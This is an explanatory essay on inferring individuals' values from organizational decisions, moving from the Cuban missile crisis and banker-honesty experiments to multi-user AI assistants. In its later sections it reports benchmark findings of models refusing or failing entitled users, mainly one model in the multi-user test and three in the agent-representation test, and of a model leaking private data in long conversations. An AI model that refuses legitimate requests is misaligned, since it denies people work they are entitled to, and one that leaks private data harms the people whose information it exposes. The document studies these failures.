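The blockade fits all three columns. To choose between them, Allison used the public record and many interviews with participants. These are much better evidence than the decision alone, but officials looking back on a crisis that ended well have a reason to remember themselves as the cautious ones.

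Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that it is often hard to tell what the models assume. They sort models of policymaking by four questions: whether there is one decision maker or several, whether several decision makers share the same goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. Allison apparently meant Models II and III to be distinct, but both can fall into the category of several imperfectly rational decision makers with conflicting goals and incomplete information. Bendor and Hammond also consider Model I too simple, because it neglects governments' uncertainty about each other's motives and capabilities, and Model III in some ways too complex. An overly complex model produces few testable predictions. Someone trying to infer values could therefore probably explain almost any decision as the result of bargaining,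 by assigning each official aims that fit.

Their classification also includes a case that Allison's models leave out, in which people share a goal and still get in each other's way. On October 4, ten days before the missiles were photographed, officials approved a flight over western Cuba, and the Defense Department and the CIA then argued about who should fly it. Allison described this as a fight over territory, but two people who cared only about getting the photographs safely could have had the same argument. The Defense Department wanted a military officer in the cockpit in case the plane was shot down, while the CIA had planes with better protection against Soviet missiles. The argument therefore doesn't show that both sides cared more about their own standing than about the missiles.

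Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of Allison's book in 1999. Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the revision does not explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

### Preferences that come with the job

Allison quoted a saying about officials, that where you stand depends on where you sit. Nobody was surprised when an admiral told a congressional investigation of the Air Force's B-36 bomber that the plane was a bad gamble with national security, while the civilian head of the Air Force praised what it could do. If almost any admiral would have said the same, the testimony reflects the man's job and is very little evidence of his own view. An admiral's praise for the bomber would have been much better evidence of what he thought.

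The admiral may have been speaking for the Navy against his own opinion. Or he may have come to want what the Navy wanted, at least while at work. Researchers who follow managers from firm to firm look for preferences that managers keep when they move, but people may lose a preference that came with a role when they leave it.

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested whether bankers behave differently after thinking about their jobs. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly divided them into two groups. One group answered seven questions about their work, such as their function at the bank, and the other answered seven about unrelated things, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results online. Each participant knew beforehand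 which side would win about $20 on each toss. To imitate the competitiveness of banking, the researchers paid participants only if their winnings at least equaled those of a randomly chosen person from a pilot study.

The 67 employees who hadn't been thinking about work reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected from honest reports. The 61 who had been reminded of their profession reported 58.2%, significantly more than the first group (p = 0.033). If people lied only in their own favor, the reminded group must have reported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins, because 16% of 50% is about eight percentage points. Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of this group cheated.

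Nobody can tell which 26% of the reminded bankers lied. An honest person wins eight or more tosses out of ten about 5% of the time, so we would expect about three such scores even among 61 honest people. The experiment can therefore reveal dishonesty in a group without showing that any particular member was dishonest. The researchers estimate that about three-quarters of the reminded bankers told the truth.

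In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Michel Maréchal, one of the researchers, said the key question was whether banking makes people more dishonest or attracts people who already are. Random assignment helps answer this because everyone in both groups had chosen to work at the same bank. When nobody had reminded them of their jobs, the bankers reported fewer wins than employees from other industries did. Someone who concluded from a banking scandal that bankers are dishonest people would have been wrong about this group.

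The reminder had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries. Questions about banking had no significant effect on 222 students either, which suggests the bankers weren't just reacting to the thought of money.

It is less clear what the reminder changed in the bankers. It doesn't seem to have made them expect more cheating from their colleagues, since in a separate experiment with 142 bank employees it didn't affect predictions of what other bankers would report. The reminded bankers agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success. Cohn and colleagues treat this as a sign of materialistic values, but the statement is about how society works, and someone could agree with it and wish it were false. Stöckl (2015) argues in *Dishonest or professional behavior?* that the data are also consistent with the reminded bankers behaving as their profession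 required.

### The same test at other banks

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with employees of two commercial banks, 620 in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. The table shows the average number of wins employees reported in ten tosses.

| Bank | Not reminded of work | Reminded of work | Difference |
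|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 5.16 | 5.82 | 0.66 |
| Asia Pacific | 5.30 | 5.40 | 0.10 |
| Middle East | 5.49 | 5.69 | 0.20 |

Neither of the new differences was statistically significant. The Asia Pacific bankers cheated a little whether or not they had been thinking about work.

In the Middle East, the reminder may not have worked. To check it, the researchers gave participants word fragments that could form banking terms. People who had answered questions about work should have found more of these terms, but the two groups found about the same number. The check itself could also be at fault. Many people completed the fragment meant to suggest "broker" as "cooker", a local word for a stove. Of the 71 reminded employees, 47 turned another fragment into "clock" and only two into "stock", perhaps because they worked at a commercial bank. The Asia Pacific study is a more serious challenge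 to the original study, because the check indicated that the reminder worked there and the sample was almost five times as large.

The new studies differed from the original in other ways. Participants could win at most about $140 instead of $200, and their winnings had to beat a colleague's instead of just matching those of someone from a pilot study. Rahwan and colleagues doubt that these changes explain the weaker result.

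Rahwan and colleagues are more concerned about which banks took part. They approached 27 financial institutions, many of which worried about what the study might find. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, 14 of the 27 were investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed. Rahwan and colleagues expect that only banks with a sound culture were willing to participate.

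*Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) describes a reply in which Cohn and colleagues agreed that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to take part. They said that the bank in their own study had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes and did trading and investment banking as well as private banking. They also said they had never meant to imply that all banks had a problematic culture, and they didn't think the new studies could show whether their result applied elsewhere. A University of Zurich (2014) summary of the original study had already warned against generalizing the result to all banks, although the researchers had also tested 80 employees of other banks and found no statistical difference from the main group.

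The results may also conflict less than they seem to. A rough calculation from the averages and the spread of scores gives a 95% range of just above 0 to 1.3 extra wins in ten tosses for the original study, −0.2 to 0.4 for the Asia Pacific bank and −0.4 to 0.8 for the Middle Eastern one. An effect of 0.25 extra wins would fit all three. So the banks may have had different cultures, or the effect may have been small everywhere and the original study overestimated it. Either way, these experiments are weak evidence that people generally become more dishonest when they think about working at a bank.

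### What does it mean that she stayed?

Staying in an organization can suggest that a member approves of what it does, since people who disapprove can often leave, but some dissatisfied members stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and trying to change things from inside "voice". Loyalty makes people slower to leave and, often, more willing to complain.

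Suppose a firm adopts a controversial policy, and an observer thinks an employee is equally likely to agree or disagree with it. Over the next year, 90% of those who agree stay and 60% of those who disagree do. If the employee stays, the probability that she agrees is

0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

so a year of continued employment has moved the observer only from 50% to 60%. Leaving is stronger evidence. Of those who agree, 10% leave for other reasons, compared with 40% of those who disagree, so the probability that someone who left disagreed is 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

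An employee's decision to stay reveals less about her values when leaving is hard. She may need the job to keep her visa or health insurance, or there may be no similar employer nearby.

| How hard it is to leave | Stay if they agree | Stay if they disagree | Chance that someone who stayed agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Moderately hard | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Very hard | 97% | 90% | 52% |

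A long career may be no better evidence than a single year. If the employee made an independent decision each year with the middle row's probabilities, staying five years would raise the chance that she agrees to 88%. But a mortgage that keeps her there in the first year will probably keep her there in the second. If everyone who stays for the first year also stays for the next four, the chance that she agrees is still 60% after five years.

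An observer can also consider whether she complained, but silence is weaker evidence of agreement in organizations where people have more reason to keep quiet. Suppose 30% of those who disagree and stay complain, and nobody who agrees does. The chance that a silent employee who stayed agrees is then 68%. If managers punish complaints and only 5% of those who disagree and stay complain, the chance falls to 61%.

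People sometimes stay in an organization because they disagree with it. Hirschman discussed officials who oppose a government's policy but remain in their posts because they believe resigning would make things worse. The more harm the organization can do, the stronger this reason becomes. If 80% of the policy's opponents stay to limit the damage and only 70% of its supporters stay, someone's staying is slight evidence that she opposes the policy.

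Joining an organization has similar problems as evidence of a person's values. Someone who turns down a job that pays $10,000 a year more to work for an environmental charity probably values something about the charity that much, but that could be the shorter hours. The charity also chose her from its applicants, so her presence there partly reflects what the people who hired her were looking for.

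Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people what they value. In 1991 Charles O'Reilly, Jennifer Chatman and David Caldwell published a method in which people sort 54 descriptions, such as "being innovative" or "being careful", by how much they would want each in an organization. Experienced members sort the same descriptions by how well they fit the organization as it is, and the researchers calculate how closely the two rankings match. People whose rankings matched their organization's were less likely to have left two years later, which supports treating staying as some evidence of shared values. However, the experienced members are describing what the organization is like to work in, and this may differ from its official values and from what its staff would prefer.

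## What should an AI system infer about the members of an organization it serves?

A company's AI assistant works from shared documents, meeting notes, support tickets and code, and several people have usually contributed to each. A ticket may show who closed a complaint but not who decided it could wait, and a code repository may not show that a manager asked for a change.

An AI assistant may have to follow the organization's authorized decisions, such as a decision to stop using a supplier. To do this, it needs to know what the organization decided and who had the authority to decide it, but not what anyone wanted. It may also have to serve each member, for instance by drafting Nadia's reports the way she likes them, and Nadia can tell it what she likes. Or it may have to predict what members want, perhaps to suggest a plan they are likely to accept. Only this prediction might require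 it to infer individual values from group decisions.

These tasks are easy to confuse. An assistant that mistakes the decision to drop the supplier for Nadia's own preference may leave the supplier out when she asks for help with a proposal to bring it back. If it instead treats her preference as the decision, it may keep ordering from the supplier.

### Ten releases without full tests

Suppose Nadia is one of five engineers on a software team. For each release, the team either ships on the planned date or waits a day for the full set of tests. It has shipped on the planned date ten times in a row. The team's AI assistant reads the release notes and records that each engineer "prefers speed to testing".

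The AI system may have treated the ten releases as ten separate choices by each engineer. If someone who prefers speed is three times as likely to make such a choice as someone who prefers testing, ten in a row turn even odds into odds of 59,049 to 1 that the engineer prefers speed.

Now suppose the assistant considers that the engineers may vote, or that a product manager may set the date without asking them. If each engineer is equally likely to prefer speed or testing, a majority vote for speed raises the chance that Nadia prefers it from 50% to 69% (11/16), while a manager's decision leaves it unchanged. If the two rules seem equally likely, and the manager was as likely to choose speed as testing, the chance is 59%. The other nine releases add no evidence if the preferences and the rule stayed the same, because the team would have made the same choice every time.

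A single observation of Nadia acting alone can outweigh the evidence from all ten releases. Suppose the repository shows that she writes tests for her own code without being asked, and that engineers who prefer testing are four times as likely to do this as engineers who prefer speed. The chance that she prefers speed then falls from 59% to 27%.

Even if an engineer did vote for speed, the stored line would mix his values with his beliefs. He may care a lot about reliability but think the tests are too out of date to catch anything. If somebody repaired them, he would want to wait for them, but the assistant would predict the opposite.

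The assistant can do most of its work without settling any of this. It should help the team ship on the planned date, because that is the team's decision, and it should write tests when Nadia asks for them.

### Several users at once

Research on assistants with several users has mostly started with an easier problem, in which the assistant already knows what everyone wants. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, treat each user as a separate principal, meaning someone on whose behalf the assistant acts. The assistant chooses an action a to

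maximize Σ wᵢUᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), where a must belong to F

Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user i, given her private information Cᵢ and her level of authority pᵢ. The w's are priority weights. F is the set of permitted actions, which excludes any that reveal information to someone without permission to see it or that satisfy a junior person's request over a conflicting one from someone senior.

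This resembles the weighted sums that economists use for households, but nobody has to infer anything because Yang and colleagues fix the weights, the utilities and the permitted actions by rule. They leave the general problem of combining preferences with varying weights to future work.

They tested 26 models in three kinds of situation:

- Conflicting instructions. A chief executive wants to halt a project, for example, and an engineer wants to continue it. The model has to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out.
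- Access control. A human resources director may see salary data and an engineer may not, though he may pretend to have permission.
- Scheduling. The model has to find a meeting time for people who may not reveal when they are free until it asks.

The table shows four of the strongest models, scored out of 100.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting private data | Serving authorized users | Scheduling meetings |
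|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it often failed people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked more as conversations went on, and its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Labs have since released newer models, which may do better.

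In a further test, four older models scheduled the same meetings with the same constraints, but a single organizer spoke for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty is therefore keeping track of who wants what, and an assistant that can't do this when people state their wishes is unlikely to do well when it has to infer them.

Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which the most junior person often had the most authority, and told the models that authority followed responsibility for the task, not job titles. Three of the four models handled this version well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority to judge who was in charge. An assistant that did the same would misread how a team makes decisions. The researchers stress that they fixed the hierarchy for the test and are not recommending it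 to companies.

Writing the rules of precedence into the prompt raised one model's accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered another's by 5.8, so it isn't a dependable solution. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) instead enforces the rules with ordinary software around the model. One component looks up what each user may see, and another works out whose requests take priority. Separate copies of the model then write each person's reply without seeing the other users' conversations, and a final check blocks any reply that contains protected information.

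With this system, none of the four models tested leaked protected data in the access-control test. An OpenAI model answered 59% of authorized requests, up from 26%. That model's accuracy in following instructions rose from 42% to 91% when users' requests were compatible and from 31% to 78% when they conflicted. But when requests conflicted, average accuracy per user was only 14% to 18% across the four models, because the system often has to turn down lower-ranking people. So an assistant can follow an organization's priorities well and still do little for most of its members.

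The final check also works by looking for listed words and figures. It can catch a salary, but a guess such as "Nadia seems to be against the plan" wouldn't be on the list.

An assistant may also have to represent one person in dealings with another. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in such conversations. In one, an agent selling a used car has to keep the owner's lowest acceptable price secret from a pushy buyer. Nine models failed in at most 20% of cases, one in 46%, and three in 54% to 75%. Those three failed mainly because they refused reasonable requests from the person they represented. Li and Shi tried prompts and several kinds of training, but none achieved both few leaks and few refusals. The other party was always a language model, and Li and Shi expect that people would be harder to resist.

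### Learning from people's own work

An assistance game models a person who knows what she wants and an assistant that has to learn what that is while helping her. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. Each person first does some work of her own. The system infers each person's reward function from that work, then acts to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards.

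Because the system sees each person's work separately, it doesn't have to disentangle a joint outcome. But each person would rather it served her own interests than everyone's combined, so she has a reason to act as though she wants something more than she does. A theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that this problem is hard to prevent by design. Roughly, a procedure in which nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting what she wants must limit the group to two possible outcomes, give one person control, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly work out the most useful way to mislead one common inference method.

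The solution relies on people experiencing the results of their own choices. Suppose Nadia and two colleagues each use one of three note-taking tools for a month. The assistant then gives the whole team the most popular tool for a second month, choosing at random if there is a tie. Nadia values a month with tool A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and C at 0.1. One colleague uses B and the other uses C.

| Tool Nadia uses | Value of her own month | Expected value of the team's month | Total |
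|---|---|---|---|
| A, her favorite | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If she cared only about the second month, she would pretend to prefer B, which would break the tie. But over both months, she does better by using A.

In general, each person maximizes β times the value of her own work plus the value of what the system does afterwards. Fickinger and colleagues call a situation "collegial" when β is large enough that acting honestly is her best strategy. They prove that β greater than M is enough if values are whole numbers from 0 to M. For a single choice, this is because pretending lowers the value of her own work by at least one point, which counts β times, and raises the value of what the system does by at most M.

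If values don't have to be whole numbers, preventing anyone from gaining by pretending requires β to be greater than M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's favorite option and a worse one. This bound can be very high, because someone who barely prefers A to B loses almost nothing by pretending. A smaller β still helps. In votes like the one about tools, raising β from 0 to 1 cuts the share of possible preferences with which a person could ever gain by pretending from 1/3 to 1/9.

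What employees do at work is often an unreliable guide to what they value. If an assistant's choice of tool will last for years, an employee might spend a month using a tool she doesn't prefer to influence that choice. People also don't choose much of their own work, so using the tool that the IT department installed reveals little about their values. And an employee who knows her manager reads the logs may behave differently, as central bankers did once they knew the public would read their transcripts.

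Honest behavior can also fail to reveal which option a group values most, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) showed in an earlier version of the paper. Suppose two people always use A, which they rate 6 against 5 for B, while a third always uses B, which she rates 10 against 0 for A. A is the choice of two of the three people, but B has the higher total rating, 20 to 12. The researchers suggest giving people repeated turns in control without carrying out any choice a person has already made, so that each reveals the rest of her ranking.

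Later research has applied the same concern to training. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) surveys work on getting people to report their preferences truthfully when several parties shape one model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the goal as training in which nobody should expect to get a model she likes better by misrepresenting her preferences in her feedback, whatever the others report.

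*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how an assistant can learn to help a single person. It lets the person's preferences change over time, but only in ways fixed before the interaction begins, and proves basic limits on learning to help someone whose preferences respond to what happens during the interaction. Employees' preferences about their work probably do respond to what an assistant does.

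### Asking, waiting, recording and declining

The most direct way to find out what Nadia wants is to ask her. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of personal assistants, includes tasks that a model can't complete properly without asking the user. In one, a user wants to move a family dinner, but none of her connected accounts contains the time she would prefer. Questions take up people's time, though, and an employee may not want to tell her company's assistant that she opposes her manager's plan.

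Reading a team's messages is a limited way to learn why its members hold their preferences. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* tested a model on Japanese group chats about choosing a restaurant, scoring its agreement with human readers from 0 to 1. The model scored between 0.92 and 0.96 at identifying the chosen restaurant and about 0.82 at judging each person's attitude to the options, but only about 0.38 at finding the reasons for those attitudes. It recognized 71% of the cases where the reason was someone's schedule, but only 37% of those where the person wanted the group to agree.

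Another option is to keep several explanations open, as the assistant did when it arrived at 59% for Nadia. Language models don't reliably do this by themselves. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models questions about people's rankings, some of which had no definite answer. The models did much worse on those, usually because they made an assumption they didn't mention. When a person's ranking of single items didn't settle which of two bundles she would prefer, the models nearly always picked the bundle containing her favorite item, even when it held one item and the other held 20.

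Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that option for some answerable questions. A range is harder to act on than a single answer, and a stored estimate such as "59% likely to prefer speed" is still a guess about a named person.

A team can reduce the need for such guesses by recording how it made each decision. If the release notes had included "date set by the product manager", the assistant would have known that the releases revealed nothing about the engineers. The assistant could also ask, but models tend not to. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two people's ratings of five options. In the main cases, one option had the highest total rating and another was best for the less satisfied person. When the request didn't specify how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single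 option 93% to 98% of the time.

When users said they wanted to decide that themselves, the models named a single option in only one of 3,600 responses and almost always explained the alternatives and asked. All three also applied either rule perfectly when told to. So they had the necessary abilities but didn't treat a missing rule as a reason to ask.

Recording the rule used for each decision takes a few words. The record can be wrong, since a team may hold a vote after its manager has made the answer obvious. It is usually better not to list who voted which way, because that would also identify the people who lost.

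Finally, the assistant can store "the team shipped without full tests" under the team's name and not attribute values to individuals. It will then be worse at predicting objections and may overlook a minority's wishes. For routine work, this seems a reasonable default if the assistant also records the rule. It can ask people directly when it needs to know more.

### Wrong guesses and right ones

If the assistant's note about Nadia is wrong, she may lose a role that calls for careful work. The assistant based its notes on her four colleagues on the same ten releases, so one misunderstanding about how the team decides affects all five. A manager may not question the notes, because people tend to assume that a group's decision reflects its members' attitudes.

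A correct guess can also do harm. Suppose a manager asks how a team of five feels about a reorganization, and the assistant accurately replies that four support it. If four members have praised it in meetings, the manager can tell that the fifth, Nadia, doesn't support it. Refusing to discuss only Nadia's opinion would expose her just as surely. One of Li and Shi's rules for agents is to decline without specifying what they are withholding, since even "I can neither confirm nor deny" reveals that there is something to hide. Their test includes workplace cases in which an agent fails if it names the witnesses.

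*PiSAs* (2026) tests whether systems of AI agents with memory leak information between the people who share them. It labels each piece of information with the users who could legitimately know it. An opinion that an assistant has inferred about a member is harder to label, because the member may never have told anyone and may not know that the assistant has stored it.

### Employment law and developers' rules

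The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or personal preferences. The line about Nadia fits that definition whether or not it is true. Her employer would need a legal basis for keeping it and would have to take reasonable steps to keep it accurate, and she could generally ask to see it. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

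The EU's AI Act adds stricter duties for "high-risk" systems. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* lists the workplace uses these duties cover, including recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks and monitoring performance. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July has postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Lewis Silkin also notes that not every AI system used at work counts as high-risk. A coding assistant might not count until somebody uses its notes to evaluate the engineers. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July.

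People who find work through delivery or ride-hailing apps have more specific protection under the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the directive includes the rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review important decisions, and to contest those decisions.

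It doesn't cover Nadia, an ordinary employee. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out that none of these three laws covers every tool that manages people in conventional jobs, and that a system can satisfy privacy rules while putting workers under excessive pressure. They want the planned Quality Jobs Act to ban intrusive surveillance and guarantee independent human review. They also want unions to bargain over how employers introduce such systems. At the end of November, the responsible European Commissioner hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December.

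AI developers publish rules about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who built the product, then those from users. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude by default gives more trust to the business deploying it than to the people using it. The business can also give different users authority over different matters, such as a project's design or its budget.

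These rankings determine whose instructions count, but not what a model should conclude about the people who gave or received them. Anthropic's document lets a business restrict how Claude helps users, but not turn Claude against their basic interests, for example by having it collect data about them illegally. An employer's request for a secret file on which engineers oppose management might violate that limit. A request for an ordinary summary of the team's opinions probably wouldn't, although the summary could reveal the same names.
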